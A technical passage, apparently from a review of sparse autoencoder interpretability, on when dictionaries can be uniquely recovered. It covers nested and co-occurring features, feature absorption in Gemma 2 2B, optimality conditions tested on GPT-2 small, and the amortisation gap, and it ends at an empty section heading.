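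Features do not occur together at random in text, so assumptions about supports matter more here than the exact power of d. *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, 2018) relaxes these assumptions with a semirandom model. A small share of the activations have random supports. An adversary sees these supports and then chooses the rest, each of which can be any set of at most k atoms. The coefficient values are still random, with symmetric signs.

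The extra activations only add information, since the random ones would determine the dictionary by themselves. But the extra ones can still make the earlier algorithms fail. If the adversary makes a group of atoms occur together most of the time, a method that averages over all the data may return the sum of the group as if it were a single atom.

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan test every candidate direction w. When the coefficients are 1 or −1 and w is a true atom, |w · x| is close to 1 for activations x that contain the atom and close to 0 for the others. A wrong direction gives values in between. For example, if the atoms a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular, the candidate (a₁ + a₂)/√2 gives about 0.71 for activations that contain only one of them. The algorithm rejects a candidate if too many values are far from both 0 and 1.

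To produce candidates, the algorithm picks a small, odd number of activations and averages the whole dataset, weighting each activation by the product of its inner products with the chosen ones. If the chosen activations come from the random share and have one atom in common, the average has a good chance of pointing almost exactly along that atom. The algorithm tries every choice of activations, and the test removes the failed candidates. The first search finds the atoms that occur most often. The algorithm then selects data in which the remaining atoms are relatively more common and repeats the search.

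This works with k active atoms for k up to about √d, however small the share of random supports, although a smaller share requires more data. If all supports are random, the limit rises to about d^(2/3), or 84 for d = 768, ignoring logarithmic and other factors. The test is quick and remains valid for k nearly proportional to d, and under a milder condition on which triples of atoms occur together. One could then identify the dictionary by testing a fine grid of directions, but in 768 dimensions a grid with a spacing of 0.1 has at least about 10⁷⁶⁷ points. There is no known efficient way to find candidate directions in this case.

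The semirandom model is closer to language than a fully random one, but ordinary text may not contain even the small share of random combinations the model requires.

### Starting from a random direction

The newest and simplest of these algorithms, from *Iterative Atom Refinement* (Christie, Moscoso and colleagues, 2026), starts from a random direction, selects the 1/n of activations with the largest inner products with it, and averages them to get the next direction. Suppose the current direction is slightly closer to atom 1 than to atom 2. If the data contain every combination of k atoms, each activation with atom 2 but not atom 1 has a counterpart with atom 1 in its place, and the counterpart has a larger inner product with the direction. The selection therefore includes at least as many activations with atom 1 as with atom 2, so the order of the atoms by closeness to the direction never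 reverses. Christie and colleagues prove that the closest atom's advantage grows so fast that, with high probability, every selected activation contains it by the third step.

Each start finds one atom at random, and n(log n + t) starts find all n atoms with probability at least 1 − e^(−t). For 4,096 atoms and a 99% chance of success, that means about 53,000 starts. The proof covers only perpendicular atoms, coefficients of 0 or 1, and data with every possible combination exactly once, so it excludes superposition. In simulations with 500 atoms, three of them active at a time, 1% of the combinations were enough to find every atom. The method also recovered all 300 atoms of random dictionaries as the number of dimensions fell from 300 to 30, which suggests that it works well beyond the conditions of the theorem.

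### Shared assumptions and gradient training

*Imaging with super-resolution in changing random media* (2025), which applies dictionary learning to imaging, says existing guarantees hold "only under highly restrictive models or assumptions". For superposition, the usual assumptions are random supports, coefficients with symmetric signs, and either small cosines between atoms or the restricted isometry property. Many of the proofs also require nonzero coefficients to be well away from zero, so that each feature is clearly on or off.

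Sparse autoencoders normally have nonnegative coefficients, which violates the assumption of symmetric signs. Barak and colleagues and Novikov and White point out that subtracting one activation from another makes the coefficients symmetric. The difference is still a sparse sum of atoms, but it has up to twice as many active atoms, or 80 in the running example. The proofs also need the signs to be independent, and subtraction doesn't ensure this if features occur together. When "Paris" and "France" are both active only in the first activation, both get a positive sign in the difference, and when they are both active only in the second, both get a negative one. Their signs therefore agree far more often than they would by chance.

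Gradient training of a sparse autoencoder, by contrast, adjusts all the atoms and the encoder together. It needs far less computation because it never compares activations with each other to find shared atoms, whereas building the overlap graph for 8 billion activations would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ inner products. But the guarantees do not apply to gradient training, and theorems about autoencoders need their own assumptions.

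Small changes to the procedure can greatly improve recovery of the dictionary. In Christie and colleagues' experiments, the method of optimal directions usually failed from a random start. A variant that updated the dictionary after a single sparse-coding step, instead of waiting for the codes to converge, found most of the atoms in one run. Restarting it a few times and then grouping similar atoms recovered the whole dictionary.

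## Features that co-occur or nest: when several dictionaries fit equally well

Features of text do not have the random supports that most recovery algorithms assume. Concepts that appear together in the data tend to be active together in the network, as *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, points out. Many concepts also nest: a golden retriever is a dog, and a dog is an animal. Some of these patterns allow several dictionaries to reproduce every activation exactly with equally sparse codes, so more data and better optimisation cannot distinguish between them.

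### Features that are always active together

Suppose a model reads weather reports that each give a temperature and a humidity. Let the temperature atom be (1, 0) and the humidity atom (0, 1), and take three reports with activations (3, 3), (5, 4) and (5, 7). A second dictionary, with atoms (2, 1) and (1, 2), gives these reports the codes (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3). Both dictionaries use two positive coefficients for every report.

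When two features are always active together, like a cat and a car in pictures that always contain both, any two directions that span the same plane fit about as well as the features' own directions. Sparsity therefore determines the plane but not the directions in it. With three such features, it determines only a three-dimensional subspace, and each of the three dictionary atoms can rotate within it in two independent ways.

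Requiring nonnegative coefficients does not help much. The two atoms must then enclose all the activations between them, but every pair wider than the true one also does this. Choosing the narrowest pair does not solve the problem either. *Intersecting Faces* (2015) studies nonnegative matrix factorization, a form of dictionary learning in which the atoms and coefficients are all nonnegative. It proves that if two features are active on exactly the same data points, tilting one atom slightly towards the other gives another valid factorization with a smaller volume, so the true dictionary never has the smallest volume.

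If two features always occur in a fixed ratio, the activations they produce lie on a line and a single atom can replace both. Peng and colleagues compare this to someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". Describing a tree without a sidewalk would then take a second word, "nosidewalk", which is a reason to have separate words if trees also appear alone.

### A child feature that needs its parent

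Now suppose that some reports give only a temperature, but none gives only a humidity. Temperature is then a parent feature and humidity its child, meaning that humidity is active only when temperature is. The temperature-only reports lie on one line, so a dictionary that describes each of them with a single coefficient must contain the temperature atom, but the humidity atom is still not uniquely determined.

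Write z_p and z_c for the coefficients of parent and child. For any number t,

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + t z_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − t a_p),

because the right side adds t z_c a_p and then subtracts it again. When the child is inactive, z_c is 0 and the code does not change. When the child is active, so is the parent, and the code has two nonzero coefficients on both sides, except where z_p + t z_c happens to be 0. Replacing a_c with a_c − t a_p therefore gives a dictionary that is at least as sparse. This works only because the child never occurs alone.

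In the following table, the dog atom is (1, 0) and the golden retriever atom is (0, 1). Each code lists the coefficient for "dog" first.

| t | Child's atom | Mongrel, (2, 0) | First retriever, (3, 2) | Second retriever, (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 2, 0 | 3, 2 | 4, 1 |
| 1 | (−1, 1) | 2, 0 | 5, 2 | 5, 1 |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | 2, 0 | 7, 2 | 6, 1 |
| −1 | (1, 1) | 2, 0 | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |
| −2 | (2, 1) | 2, 0 | −1, 2 | 2, 1 |

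The parent's direction, the child's coefficients, and the pictures on which each feature fires are the same in every row. (If atoms must have unit length, the child's coefficients change by a constant factor.) The child's direction changes, and so does the parent's strength wherever the child is active. Even the order of the parent's strengths can change, as "dog" is stronger in the second retriever when t = 0 but in the first when t = 2.

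Peng and colleagues use the identity to explain why directions in a hierarchy are "not strictly unique" even though the firing patterns stay the same. Their recovery theorem for hierarchical features therefore covers when each feature fires but not its direction.

The change in direction can be large. If the true atoms are perpendicular and of unit length, the cosine between the true child and its replacement is 1/√(1 + t²), which is 0.71 for t = 1 and 0.45 for t = 2. Requiring the dictionary to satisfy ‖Az‖ ≥ γ‖z‖ for sparse z excludes extreme values of t. For example, γ² = ½ restricts t to between about −0.58 and 0.58, but the child's atom can still turn by up to 30 degrees either way.

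Children of the same parent can shift by different amounts. Suppose the dog, golden retriever and poodle atoms are all perpendicular. The cosine between the two breeds' atoms becomes 0.5 if t = 1 for both, and −0.5 if t = 1 for one and t = −1 for the other. So a researcher cannot treat the measured angle between two related features as a fact about the model without a further assumption. Deeper hierarchies add freedom, since the golden retriever atom can shift along both "dog" and "animal".

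### What nonnegative codes rule out

If codes must be nonnegative, z_p + t z_c has to be at least 0 whenever the child is active. This holds when t ≥ −r, where r is the lowest value that the ratio z_p/z_c reaches or approaches while the child is active. In the table, the first retriever has the lowest ratio, so r is 1.5, and t = −1 is allowed but t = −2 is not. If the child can be arbitrarily strong compared with its parent, r is 0 and t cannot be negative.

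If both features have strength 1 whenever they are on, r is 1. At t = −1, the parent's coefficient is then 0 whenever the child is active, and the child's atom becomes a_p + a_c. This dictionary is sparser than the true one, which encourages feature absorption during training. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over its role.

Nonnegative matrix factorization has the same problem. In *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Gillis and Rajkó (2022) prove that a factorization can be unique only if no feature is active everywhere that another one is. Because the atoms must also be nonnegative, and a_c − t a_p can have negative entries when t is positive, the proof uses a small negative t, which adds a little of the parent's atom to the child's. For two features, the condition is also sufficient if neither atom is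 nonzero everywhere that the other is. Gillis and Rajkó remark that researchers have rediscovered this condition several times.

*Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Data Preprocessing* (2012) points out that every feature must therefore be off for at least one input. A feature that is always on counts as a parent of all the others, so every other atom can shift along it. A fixed offset, like the one in an SAE, does not cause this problem because its coefficient cannot vary between inputs.

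### Which combinations have to occur

Garfinkle and Hillar's uniqueness theorem excludes both patterns by requiring that the supports containing an atom have no other atom in common. Inseparable features violate this requirement, and so does a child, because all its supports include the parent. The parent can satisfy it even if it never occurs alone. For example, if "dog" occurs with "golden retriever" in some pictures and with "poodle" in others, the planes spanned by the two pairs meet in the direction of "dog".

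Garfinkle and Hillar prove only that their conditions are sufficient. But if coefficients can take any values, the identity shows that this requirement is also necessary. When every support that contains one atom also contains a second, we can add any multiple of the second atom to the first and adjust the coefficients without changing the fit.

Their theorem also needs varied coefficients on each support. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan constructed an example in which every pair of atoms occurs together and uniqueness still fails, because all nonzero coefficients are 1 or −1. Take the four axes of four-dimensional space as atoms. Exactly two are active at a time, all six pairs are equally likely, and the signs are random. This gives 24 equally likely activations, such as (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). Now take as rival atoms the four perpendicular vectors that, together with the axes, showed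 the limit of the coherence guarantee:

b₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1),  b₂ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1),
b₃ = ½(1, −1, −1, 1),  b₄ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1).

For example, the activation (1, −1, 0, 0) equals b₃ + b₄. Each of the 24 activations is likewise a combination of exactly two new atoms with coefficients of 1 or −1, and each such combination gives a different activation. The two dictionaries therefore produce identical distributions, although every new atom is at least 60 degrees away from every old one.

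Adding atoms that occur at random alongside these four does not remove the ambiguity. A dictionary can also contain several such blocks of four, each with two versions. With ten blocks, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 dictionaries fit equally well, however much data is collected.

Either of two changes to the activations would distinguish the original dictionary from the new one. If three of the original atoms sometimes occurred together, an activation such as (1, 1, 1, 0) would need all four new atoms. If the atoms varied in strength, an activation such as (3, 1, 0, 0) would also need all four, since it equals 2b₁ + 2b₂ + b₃ + b₄. For four atoms with two active, Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires at least seven codes on each pair of atoms, no two of them parallel. Coefficients of 1 and −1 give only two non-parallel codes per pair.

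Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan also prove a positive result: the dictionary is recoverable if every three atoms sometimes occur together. They make these assumptions:

- The atoms have unit length, and the dictionary has the restricted isometry property with a small constant, of the order of one over a power of log n.
- The number of active atoms is at most d divided by a power of log n.
- Each nonzero coefficient is 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others and of the support.
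- Every set of three atoms occurs together in a share of the activations that is not negligible, meaning at least one over some polynomial in the size of the problem.

The supports can otherwise be arbitrary. A polynomial number of activations then determines the dictionary to high accuracy, up to the order and signs of its features, although finding it may take exponential time.

This is far less than requiring every possible support. The running example has about 11 billion sets of three atoms, and a single activation with 40 active atoms covers 9,880 of them. If supports were random, each set would occur about 7,000 times in 8 billion activations. In real text, many sets of three features probably never occur together, such as those that include two mutually exclusive dog breeds. The dictionary can still be unique in such cases. For example, if only one atom is active at a time, no three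 occur together, but one activation per atom is enough to determine the dictionary.

The theorem holds even if a child never occurs without its parent. With t = 1, the parent's coefficient would be −2, 0 or 2 whenever the child is active, which the assumption about values forbids. Knowing the exact sizes of the coefficients therefore makes up for never seeing the child alone. For coefficients with random signs and sizes between 1 and some constant, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan instead require that, for any small set of other atoms, each atom sometimes occurs when none of them are active. A child that never occurs without its parent fails this condition. SAE coefficients are nonnegative and vary in size, so the result for coefficients of 1 and −1 gives little reason to expect that nested features can be identified.

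### Correlation and strict dependence

Correlated features can still have unique directions. Suppose "golden retriever" occurs without "dog" once in every thousand times it is active, perhaps because the network's "dog" feature sometimes fails to fire. A dictionary with a shifted child needs an extra coefficient on those inputs. In the running example each feature is active on about 1% of inputs, so this happens on about one input in 100,000, or roughly 78,000 times in 8 billion activations. With exact data, that is ample evidence against the shifted dictionary. But the shifted dictionary uses only about 0.00001 more active atoms per input on average, out of 40, and errors from approximate training could easily outweigh such a small difference.

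If the child never occurs alone in the training data, there is no such evidence, even if it could occur alone.

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) makes a similar distinction in studying when the most economical representation keeps different variables in separate units. Reaching every combination of their extreme values is enough, even if the variables are not independent. Two correlated features can meet this condition by sometimes occurring together, sometimes each alone and sometimes not at all, but a parent and child cannot, because the child is never on without its parent.

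*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) also allows dependent factors. It considers many prediction tasks, each of which uses only a few of the same underlying factors. The factors can be identified from these tasks if their weights vary enough across tasks, which rules out weights confined to a finite set of values or to a lower-dimensional subspace. Similarly, coefficients of 1 and −1 were too uniform in the example with four atoms.

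Strong correlation between features can still make a particular training method fail. In experiments reported in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), an SAE clearly recovered n features only when a measure of their co-occurrence was below 1/√n, or about 0.06 for 256 features.

More data may eventually separate features that are merely correlated, but not features that nest by definition, because no text describes a golden retriever that is not a dog. Determining the child's direction then requires an assumption about strengths, such as that the strengths of parent and child are uncorrelated when both are active. If that is true and the child's strength varies, only t = 0 satisfies the assumption, since any other t mixes some of the child's strength into the parent's. But the assumption may well be false. *SynthSAEBench* includes an option that makes a child stronger when its parent is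 stronger, and for such features, relying on the assumption would yield a child atom tilted towards the parent.

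## When the training objective prefers the wrong dictionary

When a child feature never occurs without its parent, the data don't determine the child's direction. Both an L1 penalty and a limit on the number of active latents favour a direction that merges the child with its parent. So even if the network uses separate directions for the two features, a dictionary with those directions has a higher loss than an incorrect one that merges them.

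### One latent for a labrador

Suppose the atoms for "dog" and "labrador" are perpendicular and of length 1, and each feature has strength 1 when active. A picture of a poodle has the activation (1, 0). A picture of a labrador has (1, 1), because labradors are dogs. With the true dictionary, the labrador activates two latents and has an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If we replace the labrador atom with the merged atom (1, 1)/√2, which also has length 1, the merged atom reconstructs the labrador by itself with a coefficient of √2. The penalty is then about 1.41, and only one latent is active. The poodle's penalty is 1 with either dictionary. Since both dictionaries reconstruct every picture perfectly, the merged one has the lower loss for any positive λ.

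Training can get from the true dictionary to the merged one without ever increasing the loss. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prove this in *A is for Absorption* by adding δ times the dog atom to the labrador atom and having the encoder lower the dog latent by δ whenever a labrador is present. Reconstruction stays perfect for every δ from 0 to 1, and the two coefficients for a labrador add up to 2 − δ. In their proof, the labrador atom can grow longer. If its length is fixed at 1, the coefficients add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ increases.

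As a result, the dog latent fires on every dog except labradors. This is called feature absorption. Someone who looked only at the pictures that activate the latent most strongly would label it "dog" and not notice that it misses labradors.

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. The arithmetic is the same as for the labrador. If every breed has its own merged atom, each dog adds 1.41 to the sparsity penalty instead of 2, and the general dog latent never fires, so training can use it for something else. Dorrell therefore describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories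 is "none of the others".

Features that split can still be easy to interpret. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for a lowercase l, and both were easy to identify. Absorption is harder to detect because the cases where a latent fails to fire look arbitrary.

### First letters in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues first reproduced absorption with artificial data made from four perpendicular features. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When the second feature could be active only if the first was, the first feature's latent stopped firing on inputs where both were active, and the second feature's atom became the sum of the two features' directions. The other two features were unaffected.

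Partial absorption occurred even without strict nesting, because the training loss allows a little reconstruction error in exchange for sparser codes. When the child feature occurred alone 5% of the time, the parent's latent still fired on inputs with both features, but with a strength of 0.67 instead of 1.

To test a real model, they needed a feature whose correct value is known for every input, so they chose the first letter of a token. They gave Google's language model Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to read the letter from the activation. They then looked for matching latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model. None of the SAEs they examined, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, identified first letters as well as the probes did.

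One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S. It fired on every S-word in a sample prompt except "short", where a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent's atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of that direction.

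Zeroing the "short" latent reduced Gemma's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent did. This effect disappeared when the experimenters removed the probe's direction from the latent's atom before zeroing the latent. Gemma was therefore using first-letter information that the SAE had stored in a latent for one word.

To measure how common this is, they looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but all the first-letter latents missed. They counted those where one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect. They found such tokens in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where the effect is spread across several latents.

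They also found absorption in TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. If a TopK SAE uses one fewer latent on a word like "short", it can use another latent to represent a different feature, which presumably lowers the reconstruction error.

### Which pairs of latents can be optimal

Dorrell derives conditions that any dictionary must meet at a minimum of the L1 objective with nonnegative codes, whatever the true features are. For two latents, the condition follows from a small change to the dictionary. Let a₁ and a₂ be their atoms, both of length 1, with an angle θ between them, and let z₁ and z₂ be their coefficients. Write m for the average of z₂ over all inputs and M for the largest value z₂ reaches while the first latent is off. For a small ε,

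z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ − εz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ + εa₁),

so the change leaves the reconstruction as it was. It affects the average L1 cost in three ways:

- The first coefficient falls by εm on average.
- The second atom becomes longer by about ε cos θ. Scaling it back to length 1 raises the second coefficient by εm cos θ on average.
- The first coefficient would be negative wherever the second latent is on and the first is off. Raising it by εM on every input prevents this, and the decoder's offset compensates for the shift.

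The total change is ε(M − m(1 − cos θ)). If this is negative, the dictionary was not at a minimum, so an optimal dictionary must satisfy

1 − cos θ ≤ M/m.

Dorrell's condition is that −cos θ must lie within the range that (z₂ − m)/m covers while the first latent is off. This rescaled coefficient is −1 when the second latent is off, so the lower end of the range matters only if the two latents are never off together. The same condition must hold with the two latents swapped.

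Sparse, independent features easily satisfy the inequality, whose left side is at most 2. If the second feature is active on 1% of inputs with strength 1, then m is 0.01, and M is 1 because the feature sometimes occurs without the first. The right side is therefore 100. Mutually exclusive features satisfy the inequality for the same reason. Correlated features do too, as long as each is sometimes strong without the other.

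Nested features violate the inequality. If the first latent is "dog" and the second is "labrador", the second is never active while the first is off, so M is 0. The inequality then requires cos θ = 1, which would make the two atoms identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a "dog" latent that fires on all dogs and a separate "labrador" latent. Splitting and absorption both make the nested features mutually exclusive, which satisfies the inequality.

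The full condition covers all latents together and is stricter. For each latent, the list of its negative cosines with the other latents must be a weighted average of their rescaled codes on inputs where that latent is off. A set of mutually exclusive categories with perpendicular atoms always satisfies this if some inputs belong to none of the categories. If about half of all inputs belong to none, the categories satisfy it whatever the angles between their atoms. These conditions are necessary for a minimum but not sufficient, so a wrong dictionary can also satisfy them.

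### Missing features and dense latents

Similar reasoning limits which features an optimal dictionary can leave out. Suppose an SAE has a dog latent but none for labradors, and a fifth of all dogs are labradors. The average dog picture then contains 0.2 of the labrador direction, so tilting the dog atom about 11 degrees toward that direction reduces the error. Dorrell's condition allows a missing feature to stay in the residual (the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct) if the feature varies widely enough while each latent is off. The labrador feature does not vary while the dog latent is off, so the dog atom has to include part of the labrador direction. A heavier penalty loosens the condition.

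Dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens, show another effect of the objective. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens. Most of those active on more than 30% had a partner pointing in nearly the opposite direction. To test whether training had created the dense latents, the researchers removed their subspace from Gemma's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents, but removing the subspace of equally many sparser latents did not have this effect. The dense directions therefore seem to be a property of the activations, and some track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph.

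The pairing, however, comes from the objective. Suppose an SAE encodes a single number x using nonnegative coefficients. If its offset is b, it needs one latent for values above b and an opposite one for values below, and the L1 penalty is close to |x − b| when λ is small. The average of |x − b| is lowest when b is the median of x. If x takes its lowest value on more than half the inputs, that value is the median, and one latent is enough. Otherwise, inputs fall on both sides of the median, and the SAE needs an opposite pair.

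Dorrell proves that adding more latents brings no improvement. This also explains why neither member of a pair fires on more than about half of all tokens. Dorrell adds that the pairs disappear with AbsoluteTopK, a variant that allows negative coefficients.

Such a pair recovers a line correctly if there is only one dense variable. Sun and colleagues warn that with several dense variables, the latents may span the right subspace but not match the model's own directions, because dense features are so often active together.

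### The test on GPT-2 small

Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on a public L1 SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. On about 65,000 tokens from the same collection, 3,700 latents were active at least 0.5% of the time. They form about 14 million ordered pairs, and none violated the condition. Lowering the activity threshold gave 77 million pairs, and none of those violated it either. Dorrell also tested groups of up to 100 latents and found none that failed, but the search was not exhaustive.

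The same SAE did worse on activations from some other layers, with 22 violations at layer 6, 146 at layer 4, and 3 at layer 10. It had none at layers 7 and 9. Most of the violations at layer 6 involved one latent that fires on some of the early tokens in a text at layer 8 but on all of them at layer 6. Other latents that also fire only near the beginning of a text then became its children.

Changing the text had a similar effect. English Wikipedia produced no pairwise violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One latent responds to foreign words such as "résumé" in English text. On French text, it fires so widely that a grammatical latent for "as" and "like" is active only when the foreign-word latent is also active. On code, a latent for stray spaces became the parent of one that normally responds to islands and beaches.

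Passing the test shows that the SAE is consistent with a minimum of its own objective on the kind of text it was trained on. It isn't evidence that GPT-2 lacks nested features, because a well-trained SAE would merge any separate directions for dogs and labradors and still pass. The violations on French text and code show only that these latents fit that data poorly, so they aren't evidence that GPT-2 has nested features.

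The pairwise test is also easy to pass. If a latent is active on 0.5% of tokens at a steady strength, M/m is 200 as long as the latent fires at least once while the other is off. A single token can therefore be enough for a pair to pass, even if its hierarchy is nearly perfect. The test on groups of latents is stricter, but Dorrell could apply it to only a small share of the possible groups.

### One atom for every ray

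The advantage of merged atoms grows with the number of features they combine. Forty nearly perpendicular atoms, each with strength 1, have an L1 penalty of 40, but their sum has a length of about √40, or 6.3, so a single atom pointing along that sum would reproduce the activation with a penalty of 6.3. In general, the length of z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ is less than z₁ + z₂ unless the atoms point the same way, so one atom aligned with the sum has a smaller penalty than the two separate atoms.

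With enough latents, the L1 objective therefore has a minimum in which each activation uses at most one latent. Dorrell shows that this takes one latent for each ray (a half-line starting at the decoder's offset) needed to cover the data. Activations within λ/2 of the offset need no latent, because the penalty for using one would exceed the error it removes.

Splitting can therefore stop, as Dorrell points out, once every ray has its own atom. On cross-shaped data, an SAE with 30 latents used only four, one for each arm. But if 40 features vary in strength from one activation to the next, hardly any two activations will lie on the same ray. The limit for a language model would then be close to one latent per activation, or about 8 billion for the data Bricken and colleagues used, and the dictionary would list the training data instead of its features.

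A mild form of this appears in much smaller dictionaries. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that SAEs with an L1 penalty, trained on points from a circle, slightly lower their loss by covering the circle with more latents. An SAE cannot then use those latents for rarer features.

### Too few active latents

Even features that do not nest can end up mixed if the SAE is allowed too few latents per input. Suppose "dog" and "leash" each occur alone in 10% of pictures and together in another 10%. Their atoms are perpendicular, their strengths are 1, and the SAE can use only one latent per picture. With the true atoms, it misses one feature in every picture that contains both, so the average squared error is 0.1. Tilting the dog atom about 32 degrees towards "leash" lowers the error to 0.038, because the SAE then reconstructs pictures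 with both features much better and pictures of dogs alone only a little worse.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, prove that in a two-feature setting of this kind the true dictionary is not even a local minimum. They also trained SAEs on artificial data with five features, two of them active on average, where the first was correlated with each of the other four. An SAE allowed an average of two active latents learned all five features. Another SAE started from the true dictionary but was allowed an average of only 1.8, and its atoms for the other four features gained a component of the first. When the correlations were negative, so was this component. Because negative correlations are common in language, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of "Harry Potter".

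In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE limited to 5 active latents reached a squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary under the same limit had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which here would have led them to reject the correct dictionary. Allowing too many active latents also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct, whereas allowing too few affected every latent.

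For a real model, the right number of active latents is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine between atoms, because atoms that share components of the same features overlap more. In the test with 50 features, this average was lowest at the true number, 11. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active, and many public SAEs use fewer than 100. Small sets of latents also predicted properties of text best when roughly 200 were active.

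The estimate is rough because in one Gemma layer the average stayed almost flat over a wide range. The best value may also depend on the feature. In the earlier first-letter experiments, latents were cleanest when 25 to 100 of them were active.

Two changes to training helped with artificial data. Starting with 20 active latents and gradually reducing them to the correct 11 gave the right features, whereas starting with 2 and increasing to 11 left many wrong ones. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, settled near the correct number of active latents over a wide range of penalties. On Gemma, when many latents were active, they also predicted properties of text much better than SAEs that fix the average number of active latents.

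A penalty can also be heavy enough to remove specific features altogether. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this happens for a family such as fruits. Each fruit's atom is the sum of a shared direction of length 1 and a perpendicular direction of its own with length α. If k fruits are active and each active latent costs λ, describing them separately costs λk. A single "fruit" atom costs λ plus a squared error of α²k, which is less once λ exceeds

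α²k/(k − 1).

For three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, although here the general feature absorbs the specific ones. In TopK SAEs trained on artificial data, the switch occurred within one step of the predicted sparsity in 12 of 16 settings.

Matryoshka SAEs are meant to preserve general features. They nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and training pushes the smallest towards the most general directions. According to Zhang and colleagues, these SAEs performed best at moderate sparsity on SAEBench, a set of benchmarks that includes a test for absorption. But if an atom in the smallest dictionary is reserved for "fruit", Zhang and colleagues expect the threshold for losing the individual fruits to fall to α², or 0.25 in the example, so a lighter penalty would remove them.

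## Recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders

Theorems about dictionary learning usually consider every dictionary that fits the data and assume that each activation has its best sparse code. An SAE's encoder, however, computes each code in a single step rather than searching for the best one, its loss only approximates the number of active atoms, and gradient training may stop before it reaches the lowest loss. An SAE can therefore miss the true dictionary even when that dictionary is unique.

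### The amortisation gap

An SAE "amortises" sparse coding by learning one formula that computes the codes for all activations. The amortisation gap is how much worse these codes are than those an exact sparse-coding solver would find. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the gap cannot be zero in superposition if features combine freely.

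Their proof compares the ranks of matrices, but a shorter argument gives the same result. When latent i is on, its value for an activation x is w_i · x + b_i, where w_i is its row of the encoder and b_i its offset. If this value must equal the strength of "dog", it must be the same for a picture of a dog and a picture of the same dog with a car. The activations for the two pictures differ by a multiple of the car atom, so w_i must be perpendicular to that atom, and likewise to every other atom that can occur with "dog". But in a generic overcomplete dictionary, the dog atom is a weighted sum of the others, so w_i is perpendicular to it too, and the latent cannot respond to dogs. TopK and JumpReLU encoders have the same problem, because they leave the values of active latents unchanged. The argument does not apply if only one feature is active at a time.

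The theorem rules out exact codes but does not quantify the error. In the running example, suppose the atoms are random, 40 of them are active at strength 1, and the encoder computes the inner product of the activation with each atom. Interference from the other active atoms then has a standard deviation of about 0.23. With a threshold of 0.7, the encoder misses about 4 of the 40 active atoms and wrongly activates about 4 inactive ones. Basis pursuit would typically find the exact code at this sparsity.

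O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. Codes this sparse are unique for a generic dictionary of this size. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding produced codes that correlated over 10% better with the true ones than the SAE's did, and a dictionary that was about 10% better. An encoder with a hidden layer also beat the one-step encoder when both were trained to predict the true codes, and its advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

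On GPT-2 small, an encoder with a hidden layer had a slightly lower reconstruction error than a standard SAE (0.055 against 0.061) and used fewer active latents (31 against 36). Its latents were also easier to interpret. When GPT-4o wrote a description of each latent and then predicted where it would fire, the median score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for the SAE. These scores measure how well a description fits a latent and don't show whether GPT-2 uses it, so they don't resolve Bricken and colleagues' worry that a stronger encoder might find features the network cannot access.

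*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap closes only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough. Some researchers repeat the encoding step, as in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). Other theorems assume that part of the gap is absent. For example, Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs agree if every code has the best possible coefficients for its active atoms.

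### Recovery when features almost never overlap

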